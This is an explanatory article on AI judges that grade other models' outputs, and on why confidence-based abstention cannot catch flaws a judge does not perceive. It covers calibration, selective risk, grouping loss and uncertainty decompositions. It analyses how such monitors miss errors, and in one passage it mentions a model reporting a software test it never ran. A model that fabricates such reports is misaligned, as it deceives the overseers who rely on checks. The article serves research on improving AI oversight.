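# Why an AI evaluator cannot flag errors it is unable to perceive

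## AI judges, confidence scores and the option to abstain

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict on another model's output. Developers rely on judges because models produce far more text, code and mathematics than people can check. Some developers also let the judge abstain when its confidence in a verdict is low, so a person or a stronger judge decides instead.

Suppose an AI judge receives a forty-page mathematical proof with one invalid step. It detects nothing wrong and returns the verdict "valid" with 95% confidence. A mathematician reviews only the proofs on which confidence falls below 90%, so nobody checks this one. The safeguard would have worked if the judge had been unsure, but it missed the invalid step and so had no reason to be. Unless a judge's confidence can be reliably low on flaws it does not detect, abstention will catch the cases that look difficult to the judge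 but let through those that only look easy.

AI judges sometimes accept invalid proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 research-level proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. A judge that assessed each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it accepted looked rigorous but contained false mathematics from areas where the model was weak. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Neither including a correct solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

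Other results are better. *QED* (2026) presents a system that writes proofs for open research problems and checks them with a verifier that uses the newer GPT-5.5. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level lemmas, experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs an AI judge had accepted. These samples are small and the models differ, so the figures show that confident-looking acceptances can be wrong but give little indication of how often.

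### What a judge takes in and returns

The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model), goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes three set-ups, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4's preferences agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. It did much worse on mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on 10 questions. The errors included an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it. With a reference solution, the number of errors fell to 3.

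Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, give a general scheme for a judge's inputs and outputs. The judge receives an item, an instruction to assess it alone, in a pair or in a list, a set of criteria, and sometimes a reference. It returns a number, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A pass-or-fail verdict is the simplest result and the easiest to reason about, since it is either right or wrong.

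Developers now use these verdicts for much more than grading chatbots. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) lists comparing models, filtering synthetic training data, and providing reward signals for reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. A missed flaw distorts the ranking in a comparison, but it does more harm in reinforcement learning because the model is rewarded for the flaw.

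### How a judge abstains

Machine-learning researchers use the term selective prediction for a model that answers some cases and declines others. For a judge it works as follows. The judge processes an output x and produces a verdict. Some procedure then computes a confidence c(x), a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely the verdict is to be right. The developers have fixed a threshold λ beforehand, and the system applies one rule:

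answer if c(x) ≥ λ, otherwise abstain.

Systems differ in how they handle uncertain verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a commercial judging service in the simplest arrangement, where uncertain cases go to a stronger LLM judge whose decision is final. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add a web search. If the judge's first verdict is too uncertain, the system runs the search and the judge assesses the answer again using the results. Only if the second verdict is also too uncertain does the judge abstain and flag the case for human review. In both designs, the confidence score alone determines whether the first verdict is checked further, so a confident verdict triggers neither a search nor a second opinion.

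Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Write g(x) = 1 when the judge answers and g(x) = 0 when it abstains, and write ℓ(x) = 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. With E for the average over all cases,

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and the abstention rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. If a judge receives 1,000 outputs, answers 700 and gets 21 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.70, its abstention rate is 0.30 and its selective risk is 21/700, or 3%. Those 21 wrong verdicts are called confident errors because they cleared the confidence threshold.

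A cautious developer might respond by raising the threshold λ. Suppose this cuts the answered cases from 700 to 500. If most of the 21 errors scored just above the old threshold, the new one removes them and selective risk falls. If all 21 had confidence scores near the top, the new threshold removes 200 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and selective risk rises from 3% (21/700) to 4.2% (21/500). So the value of abstention depends on how the score ranks wrong verdicts against right ones.

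Calibration is a different property. A judge is calibrated if verdicts that it gives with confidence p are right in a share p of cases: 70% of those at 0.7, 95% of those at 0.95. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. With n verdicts in total and bins B₁, B₂ and so on,

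ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding what to escalate. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 confidence on every case, its calibration error is zero, but no confidence threshold separates its mistakes from its correct verdicts. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats calibration and separating correct verdicts from mistakes as different tasks, where success at one does not imply success at the other. The judge with the forty-page proof may even have been calibrated, since a calibrated judge is still wrong on one in twenty of the verdicts it gives 0.95 confidence.

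### Origins of selective prediction

The option to abstain is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions so that a designer could work out when a machine should refuse to read a character. Chow (1970) described the general trade-off between errors and rejections. In both papers, Chow assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities, which nobody does for the outputs of a language model.

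El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and analysed what a system can achieve when it learns from examples. They used the definitions of coverage and risk given above and found a strategy that never errs on the cases it answers. The system keeps every candidate rule that fits all its training examples, answers only where those rules all agree, and abstains everywhere else. In unfavourable settings, it may abstain on everything. The guarantee requires noise-free labels and a correct rule among the candidates. Without a correct rule, the candidates can all agree and still be wrong, which is close to the situation of a judge that has no concept of the flaw it is assessing.

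Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the method to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They took a trained image classifier, used its highest output value as the confidence score, and searched for a threshold that would keep the error rate under a chosen limit. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. An ideal score, by their definition, only has to rank wrong answers below right ones, and they acknowledged that no real score does this perfectly.

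### Where the confidence score comes from

An image classifier has an obvious confidence score, but a language model that has written two pages of reasoning and the word "valid" has several possible scores, which measure different things.

| Source of the score | What it reads | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability that the judge assigned to the words of its verdict (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which a language model writes) | Access to the model's output probabilities |
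| Stated number | The judge's written reply to a request for its confidence | An extra line in the prompt |
| Agreement across repeated samples | The share of repeated runs on the same case that end in the same verdict | Several runs, often ten or more |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | How far several judges, or one judge under several prompts, diverge | Several models or prompts |
| Probe on internal activations | The numbers inside the network as it processes the case, from which a small separate model predicts whether the verdict is right | Access to the network's internals, and verdicts already marked right or wrong |

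Token probability was long the default measure of a judge's confidence, but it is becoming harder to use. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned these probabilities, and Google withdrew them from Gemini at version 3.1 Pro. Where they are available, they can be uninformative: *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they climb above 0.999 when the judge must answer in a fixed data format. For three judges from the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

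Language models are known for overstating their confidence, and newer models still do so to some extent. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot test on legal questions, not judging, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list or abstain if the list contained none. When no option was correct, it chose one anyway 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Even so, a confidence threshold of 0.90 removed many of the wrong choices. Inflated scores can therefore help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data.

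Prompting can reduce a judge's overconfidence. Hsiao's prompt tells the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and to argue for both verdicts before choosing. On a set of tasks that test whether a text is faithful to its source, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Hsiao also compared stated confidence with token probability in the GPT models that still return token probabilities. In the newer ones, stated confidence was more reliable on subjective tasks, which reverses the older advice to prefer token probability.

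*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) is less favourable to stated confidence. It measures resolution, the degree to which a score separates right answers from wrong ones. In its experiments on open-weight models, agreement across samples had roughly twice the resolution of a stated number but took about ten times as much computation. The two findings are compatible, since Hsiao compared stated numbers with token probabilities on commercial models and did not test repeated sampling. Some of the disagreement in this literature may also come from the method of comparison, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that changing the method can change which signal looks better even when the answers stay the same.

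Probes did best in the experiments of Radharapu and colleagues, at least on familiar material. They trained a linear model to predict from the judge's activations at the last token whether its verdict was correct. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, on tasks with objectively correct answers, expected calibration error was 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence, 0.208 for agreement across ten samples and 0.025 for the probe. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the probe had not seen in training, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.045 compared with 0.067 for the probe. The researchers attribute this to the judges being right so often on RewardBench that their habitual overconfidence looks like good calibration.

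This evidence doesn't show that any one signal is safe to use alone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared a stated confidence number, a token-probability score and agreement across samples on 50 difficult science questions. All three correlated only weakly with correctness (rank correlations of 0.21, 0.19 and 0.31), and with so few questions the differences between them could be chance. All five scores also depend on what the judge, or a group of judges, has extracted from the output, so a flaw that doesn't affect what they extract cannot lower any of the scores.

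### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data, a better model or more information could reduce it. For example, a judge checking a drug dosage without the current prescribing information is uncertain in this way, and having that document would settle the question.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the case itself, so more knowledge would not remove it. An AI judge faces this uncertainty when it must decide which of two summaries covers the more important content and competent readers disagree. In the expert ratings that Hsiao used, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 on whether a summary was faithful to its source but only 0.40 on whether it was relevant.

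## Why a confidence score cannot separate outputs the judge represents alike

The judge in the forty-page proof example was confident because the invalid step did not change anything the judge extracted from the text. The same reasoning applies to any judge and any confidence score.

### The argument and its bound

The judge turns everything it receives, X, into a representation Z, which is whatever it extracts from X and can base a decision on. Its verdict, its confidence and its choice to abstain depend only on Z and on chance, which plays a role because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

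If the judge's representation Z has the same distribution for a class of flawed outputs, such as proofs with one particular kind of invalid step, as for a class of sound ones, the judge will abstain equally often on both. This is because it applies one rule to the same mix of representations.

Most flaws affect Z at least slightly, so its distributions for flawed and sound outputs are rarely identical. The graded version of the argument is that the abstention rates on the two kinds of output differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of representations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

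The proof takes a few lines. Let p₁(z) be the probability of representation z among flawed outputs, p₀(z) its probability among sound ones, and a(z) the probability that the judge abstains when it has formed z. Then

abstention rate on flawed − abstention rate on sound = Σ a(z) · [p₁(z) − p₀(z)].

Dropping every term in which p₁(z) is smaller than p₀(z) cannot lower the sum, because those terms are zero or negative. Replacing a(z) with 1, its largest possible value, in the remaining terms cannot lower it either. The result is the total excess of p₁ over p₀, which equals d, so the original sum is at most d. Swapping the two classes gives the same limit in the other direction.

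If the distance is 0.1 and the judge abstains on 5% of sound outputs, it abstains on at most 15% of flawed outputs and gives a verdict on at least 85% of them. Even 15% is hard to reach, because the judge would have to abstain on every representation that is more common among flawed outputs and on none that is more common among sound ones.

The proof applies to any decision based on Z. If the distance is 0.1 and the judge confidently accepts 90% of sound outputs, it also confidently accepts at least 80% of flawed ones. Moving the threshold or rescaling the confidence score doesn't help, because neither changes Z. A search tool, a different prompt or a stronger model can change Z, so they might help. If the judge runs ten times on each case, Z has to include what it extracts in all ten runs, which may make the distance larger than for one run.

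When half the outputs are sound and half are flawed, the best possible classifier that sees only Z has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2, or 55% when the distance d is 0.1. Researchers can therefore estimate a lower bound on d from the accuracy of a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, did something similar for image networks, studying the detection of images unlike those in the training data. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on a network's internal features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors never have labelled examples of unfamiliar images, so the researchers treat the oracle's result as a ceiling for any method that uses the same features. On a difficult test set, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tried. A more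 powerful classifier might recover some of that shortfall from the same features.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the overlap occurs. The researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the training examples had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and confidence scores computed from those features overlap too.

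### A calibrated judge with 35 hidden errors

In this example, a judge that can abstain receives 1,000 outputs, called population A to distinguish them from a population B introduced later. The outputs fall into three groups according to how the judge represents them.

| Group | Outputs | Flawed | Verdict | Confidence | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look clean | 700 | 35 | sound | 0.95 | 35 |
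| Visibly flawed | 100 | 100 | flawed | 1.00 | 0 |
| Puzzling | 200 | 80 | sound | 0.60 | 80 |

Within each group the judge represents all outputs alike, so it gives them the same verdict and the same confidence. Because only three confidence values occur, every possible threshold has the same effect as one of these:

| Threshold | Abstention rate | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
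| 0.60 | 0% | 115 of 1,000 | 11.5% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 35 of 800 | 4.4% |
| 0.96 | 90% | 0 of 100 | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the judge abstains on the puzzling outputs, which removes 80 errors and requires 200 reviews. That is a worthwhile trade, but the other 35 errors remain. Raising the threshold to 0.96 removes them only because the judge then abstains on all 700 clean-looking outputs as well. Reviewers have to read all 700 to find the 35, because the score does not distinguish those errors from the rest and so no threshold can isolate them.

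This judge is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. Its verdicts are right in 100 of 100 cases at 1.00 confidence, 665 of 700 (95%) at 0.95, and 120 of 200 (60%) at 0.60. Its AUROC is about 0.80, because most of its wrong verdicts have low confidence. A developer who checked both the calibration error and the AUROC would have little reason to suspect the clean-looking group.

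Recalibration can't help a judge that is already calibrated, and it does little to improve how any judge's confidence scores rank its verdicts. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real confidence scores with an ideal score that ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. The judge in population A is right on 885 outputs, so with an ideal score it could answer 800 without a mistake. Its actual accuracy at that coverage is 4.4 percentage points lower, a shortfall they call the selective classification gap. They point out that if recalibration preserves the order of the scores, the judge answers the same cases at each coverage, so the gap doesn't change.

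Their experiments on image classifiers fit this. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. That improvement is consistent with the argument because, in the terms used here, the five networks together have a richer Z than any one of them.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures the differences within population A that are not captured by calibration. It arises when cases with the same confidence have different true probabilities of being right. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a cancer-risk classifier. Among the people to whom the classifier assigns a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, so it is calibrated. But those people could consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in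 which only 20% do.

The measure comes from splitting up the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Let S be the judge's confidence and let Y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let Q be the true probability that the verdict is right given everything in X, and let C be the average of Q over all cases with the same confidence. Then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²].

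The first term on the right is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated judge. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. The last is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the judge reports the true probability every time.

Suppose that the text of each clean-looking output settles whether it is flawed. Then Q is 1 for the 665 sound outputs and 0 for the 35 flawed ones, with an average of 0.95. The grouping loss in this group is

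0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The same calculation for the puzzling group gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Weighted by size, the puzzling outputs contribute 0.048 to the grouping loss of the whole population, and the clean-looking ones contribute 0.033. More than half of the total in population A therefore comes from cases on which the judge abstains at a threshold of 0.90, so a large total doesn't mean that the judge makes many errors with high confidence.

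Perez-Lebel and his co-authors also estimated grouping loss in real networks available in 2022. They took cases with similar confidence, used a decision tree to divide them into regions, and compared the share of right answers across regions. Most of the 15 pre-trained vision models they tested showed substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Recalibration didn't remove it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. BART, a language model they used to assign topics to questions, similarly showed grouping loss on topics absent from its training and no sign of it on the others. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later extended this work to language models that generate text.

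The estimates are lower bounds, and they could be far too low here because the decision tree divided the cases using the network's own features from its second-to-last layer. It could detect differences that were present in those features but not reflected in the confidence score. If flawed and sound cases have the same features, as in the clean-looking group, the tree cannot separate them and the grouping loss goes undetected, so the estimate could be near zero despite all 35 errors.

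### What counts as a representation

The argument would hardly ever apply if Z meant the raw numbers inside the network. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that shared a state, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the states at all positions. If the text determines whether an output is flawed, a flawed output and a sound one cannot share a state. The total variation distance between the two classes is then 1, and the bound only limits the difference in abstention rates to 100 percentage points.

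A judge's internal state can identify a text word for word without making the text's flaw available to the judge. Similarly, an encrypted message contains the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) develops this idea by measuring information relative to what an observer with limited computing power can compute. Under this measure, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

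We can restate the bound by considering only the abstention rules that the judge could compute from its internal state. We then replace d with the largest gap in abstention rates that any of those rules produces between flawed and sound outputs. Rabanser and Papernot use a distance of this form to limit the damage when new data differ from the training data. The restated bound is true by definition, so it proves very little by itself. Its implications for a given judge and kind of flaw depend on the size of the gap, which only experiments can show.

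Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a testable version. They fix a class of predictors and call a set of cases α-indistinguishable if, within that set, every predictor's output has a covariance with the true outcome of at most α in absolute value. For a judge, the outcome is whether an output is flawed or sound, and π is the share of flawed outputs in the set. The covariance between abstaining and being flawed equals π(1 − π) times the gap between the abstention rates for flawed and sound outputs. For the clean-looking outputs, π is 0.05, so an α of 0.001 limits the gap to 0.001/0.0475, or about 2 percentage points.

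### Three reasons for missing a flaw

Saying that a judge "cannot perceive" a flaw can mean that the flaw is not in the input, that it is in the input but the judge doesn't represent it, or that the judge represents it but the information doesn't affect the verdict. The argument strictly applies only in the first two cases.

Sometimes the judge's input does not contain the flaw. For example, a model may report the result of a software test it never ran, in exactly the words an honest report could use. A judge that sees only the report receives the same input X in both cases, so even a stronger judge could not tell them apart. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes this situation for predictions in general. A human expert sees the algorithm's data X and additional information U, such as what a doctor notices while examining a patient. No algorithm that works from X alone can supply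 what U adds, even if it is more accurate than the expert overall.

If nothing in the text distinguishes the 35 flawed outputs from the 665 sound ones, the true probability that an output is sound given X is 0.95 for all 700. In the Brier score, the grouping loss of the clean-looking group then falls to zero, and the same 0.0475 becomes irreducible loss, because no way of reading the text would remove the errors.

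When a flaw is in the input but the judge doesn't represent it, another reader of the same input may still find it. In a medical example, Alur and his co-authors compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for 148 of the patients (29.6%), so they were wrong about everyone in this group who didn't have the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients in this group without the condition, although they also missed some of the real cases. They saw only the X-rays, so the images must have contained the information. However, the comparison used the algorithms' yes-or-no predictions, and finer scores might have separated some of the 148. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which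 may favour human readers.

In the remaining situation, the judge's internal states carry the relevant information but its verdict doesn't reflect it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports signs of this on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy could have come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

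The distance between the classes in Z is large here, so the bound permits a large difference in abstention, and a better way of reading Z could achieve it. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this with a probe on the same benchmark. The probe's confidence was a much better guide to abstention than the margin of the judge's own verdict, which did worse than chance. But reading the internal states gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric. Those tasks are closer to checking one proof than comparing two answers is, so the LLMBar result may not carry over to a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts.

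It is often hard to tell whether a judge gave a wrong verdict because it lacked the information or because it failed to use or express it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used it. A failed probe is also ambiguous. According to *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a model may form the right judgement but express it wrongly, and the way it has to express the judgement can distort what a probe reads from the final hidden state.

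### Flagging a region and flagging an error

An AI judge can still report low confidence in a proof without detecting the invalid step. If it recognizes that the proof relies on algebraic geometry, and its verdicts on algebraic geometry have often been wrong, it can lower its confidence for that reason. Similarly, a mathematician can decline to check a proof because it comes from an unfamiliar field, without having found an error in it.

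This objection is correct. The judge can have low confidence without detecting the flaw, so abstention can catch errors that the judge would never have found. In population A, for example, a threshold of 0.90 makes the judge abstain on all 200 puzzling outputs, which avoids 80 wrong verdicts even though the judge identified none of the 80 flaws.

But the judge responds to a feature that sound and flawed outputs share, here the field of mathematics. If it represents sound and flawed proofs in that field alike, the bound applies within the field, and the judge abstains on both equally often. It flags a region, meaning a class of outputs on which its verdicts are unreliable. It cannot flag the errors within that region, because it would have to abstain more often on flawed outputs than on sound ones that look the same to it. A flagged output is therefore no more likely to be flawed than any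 other in its region. Among the puzzling outputs, 40% are flawed, and the reviewer has to check all 200.

To flag a region, the judge must also recognise it, which image classifiers often fail to do. In experiments by Li, Lu and their co-authors, networks were nearly as uncertain about ordinary photographs containing several objects as about images of unfamiliar kinds, and uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar images caused no uncertainty at all. Thresholds set to let through 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These networks had learned a fixed list of categories, and a language model with much broader training may recognise unfamiliar material more often.

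A region flag is more useful when the flaws are concentrated in the region it marks. Suppose that 300 of the 700 clean-looking outputs come from one unfamiliar field, which the judge recognises, and that these contain 30 of the 35 flaws. Calibrated confidence is then 0.90 inside the field and 0.9875 outside it. With the threshold at 0.95, the judge abstains on half of all outputs, and its selective risk falls from 4.4% to 1%. Reviewers find one flaw for every ten outputs they read from the field, and 5 confident errors remain. If the field contained only 15 of the 35 flaws, in proportion to its size, confidence would be 0.95 both inside and outside it. Sending those 300 outputs to reviewers would catch 15 flaws, the same as the average for a random 300, and 5% of the other 400 would still be flawed.

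## Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when the judge lacks competence

A judge's low confidence on a whole field of mathematics is epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of knowledge about that field. Many methods are meant to measure this kind separately from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself. If they worked for flaws beyond the judge's competence, a developer could set the abstention threshold on epistemic uncertainty, and the judge would abstain wherever it knew too little. But the most widely used methods can give an estimate of zero epistemic uncertainty for such flaws, and researchers disagree on whether uncertainty about them counts as epistemic.

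### One flaw, two classifications

The judge in population A represented 700 proofs in the same way, and 35 of them were flawed. If the developers give it thousands more labelled proofs of this kind but leave its representation unchanged, it can estimate the 5% flaw rate more precisely, but it still cannot tell which proofs are flawed. By the usual definition, uncertainty that more data cannot reduce is aleatoric, so this judge's uncertainty about which proofs are flawed is aleatoric, as if the flaws were random. A mathematician who reads the same proofs can tell which are invalid, so for her the uncertainty is epistemic.

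Entropy measures how much uncertainty is at stake. If p is the probability that an output is sound, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 0 when the answer is certain and peaks at 1 bit when p, the probability of one of the answers, is 0.5. For the clean-looking outputs, p is 0.95, which gives 0.286 bits per output. How much of this uncertainty remains depends on what the judge or reviewer is allowed to use.

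| Where the flaw is | What the reader may use | Bits left | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | The judge's present representation and more labelled examples | 0.286 | Aleatoric |
| In the text | The same text and enough expertise to read it | 0 | Epistemic |
| Not in the text, as with a software test that never ran | The text and any amount of expertise | 0.286 | Aleatoric |
| Not in the text | The text and a log of which tests ran | 0 | Epistemic |

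Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that conflicting definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty make the distinction unsuitable for language models that interact with users. In one of their examples, a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, and it misses the curve even with infinite data. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no other straight line would remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would. The same disagreement applies to a judge with a fixed representation, since more data would not remove the errors caused by that representation.

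Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict as well. Suppose training leaves a learner with only two plausible models for a case, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models consider it to be at its maximum here, since the two models disagree completely. Others hold that it shrinks as the learner rules out models, so they consider it close to zero because only two are left. A third group measures it by distance from the training data, so for them it depends on how many similar cases the learner has seen.

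Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, found a similar split over misspecification, where no model in the chosen class matches the truth. Some researchers assume their class is large enough to avoid the problem, and others count misspecification as epistemic uncertainty. Most commonly, researchers ignore misspecification even though it exists. Smith, Kossen and colleagues also criticised the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, cite that paper among works that cast doubt on the theory behind the usual decompositions.

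Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, keep the distinction but make it explicitly relative. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce. A coin toss is normally aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic for somebody who can measure the coin's full physical state. For a language model, the experiment may be a clarifying question or a document search. If C is the information it would provide and Y the answer, the epistemic part is the expected drop in entropy,

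I(Y; C) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | C)].

This definition suits abstention because sending a case to a reviewer is an experiment. An expert who can tell whether each clean-looking output contains an error removes 0.286 bits of uncertainty per output, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic relative to that expert. Under this definition, a judge with a search tool or a test log also faces different epistemic uncertainty from a judge without them.

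However, the judge can't use the definition to decide which outputs to send for review. Before the review, the expected gain is the same 0.286 bits for all 700 clean-looking outputs, and 0.971 bits for each puzzling output, where the judge's confidence is 0.60. Ranking outputs by expected gain therefore gives the same order as ranking them from least to most confident.

### How an ensemble divides its uncertainty

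The usual way to separate the two kinds is to ask several models, or one model with several plausible settings, for a probability. The result is a second-order prediction, meaning a distribution over probabilities in place of a single one. If member i of an ensemble assigns the probability pᵢ to "sound", and p̄ is the average over all members, then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members estimates the aleatoric part, since it measures how unsure each member is on its own. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, and it estimates the epistemic part. It is zero when all members give the same probability and grows as they diverge.

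Consider two ensembles of five judges, each assessing one proof.

| Probability that the proof is sound | Average | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.99 from three, 0.50 from two | 0.794 | 0.734 bits | 0.448 bits | 0.285 bits |

In the divided ensemble, the three judges at 0.99 each have an entropy of 0.081 bits and the two at 0.50 each have 1 bit, so the average entropy is (3 × 0.081 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.448 bits. The average probability is 0.794, which has an entropy of 0.734 bits. The difference of 0.285 bits (after rounding) comes from the disagreement between the judges.

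Because the judges in the agreeing ensemble all give the same probability, the whole 0.286 bits counts as aleatoric. If the proof is one of the clean-looking outputs, a mathematician could remove that uncertainty by reading it. The judges all lack the same knowledge, and the decomposition treats the resulting uncertainty as randomness in the proof. If all five were guessing, with a shared probability of 0.50, the total would be 1 bit and the epistemic estimate would still be zero.

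A more varied ensemble could do better. If one judge detects the invalid step and assigns a low probability, the disagreement appears in the epistemic estimate. But at least one judge must represent the flaw differently from the others, and how often real judges share their errors is an empirical question.

Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task on which only epistemic uncertainty should help.

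### Noise, bias and variance

The failure of the agreeing ensemble is an instance of a more general problem. Jiménez and colleagues argue that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they measure only part of a model's variance and omit its bias. They start from the standard decomposition of a model's expected loss:

expected loss = noise + bias + variance.

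For squared error this takes a familiar form. Let f(x) be the true average outcome for input x, σ²(x) the variance of the noise around it, f̂(x) the prediction of one trained model, and f̄(x) the average prediction over many retrainings. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

Noise is aleatoric, while bias and variance are both epistemic because a better model or more data could reduce them. The position paper divides bias and variance further and compares the parts with what a deep ensemble measures. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

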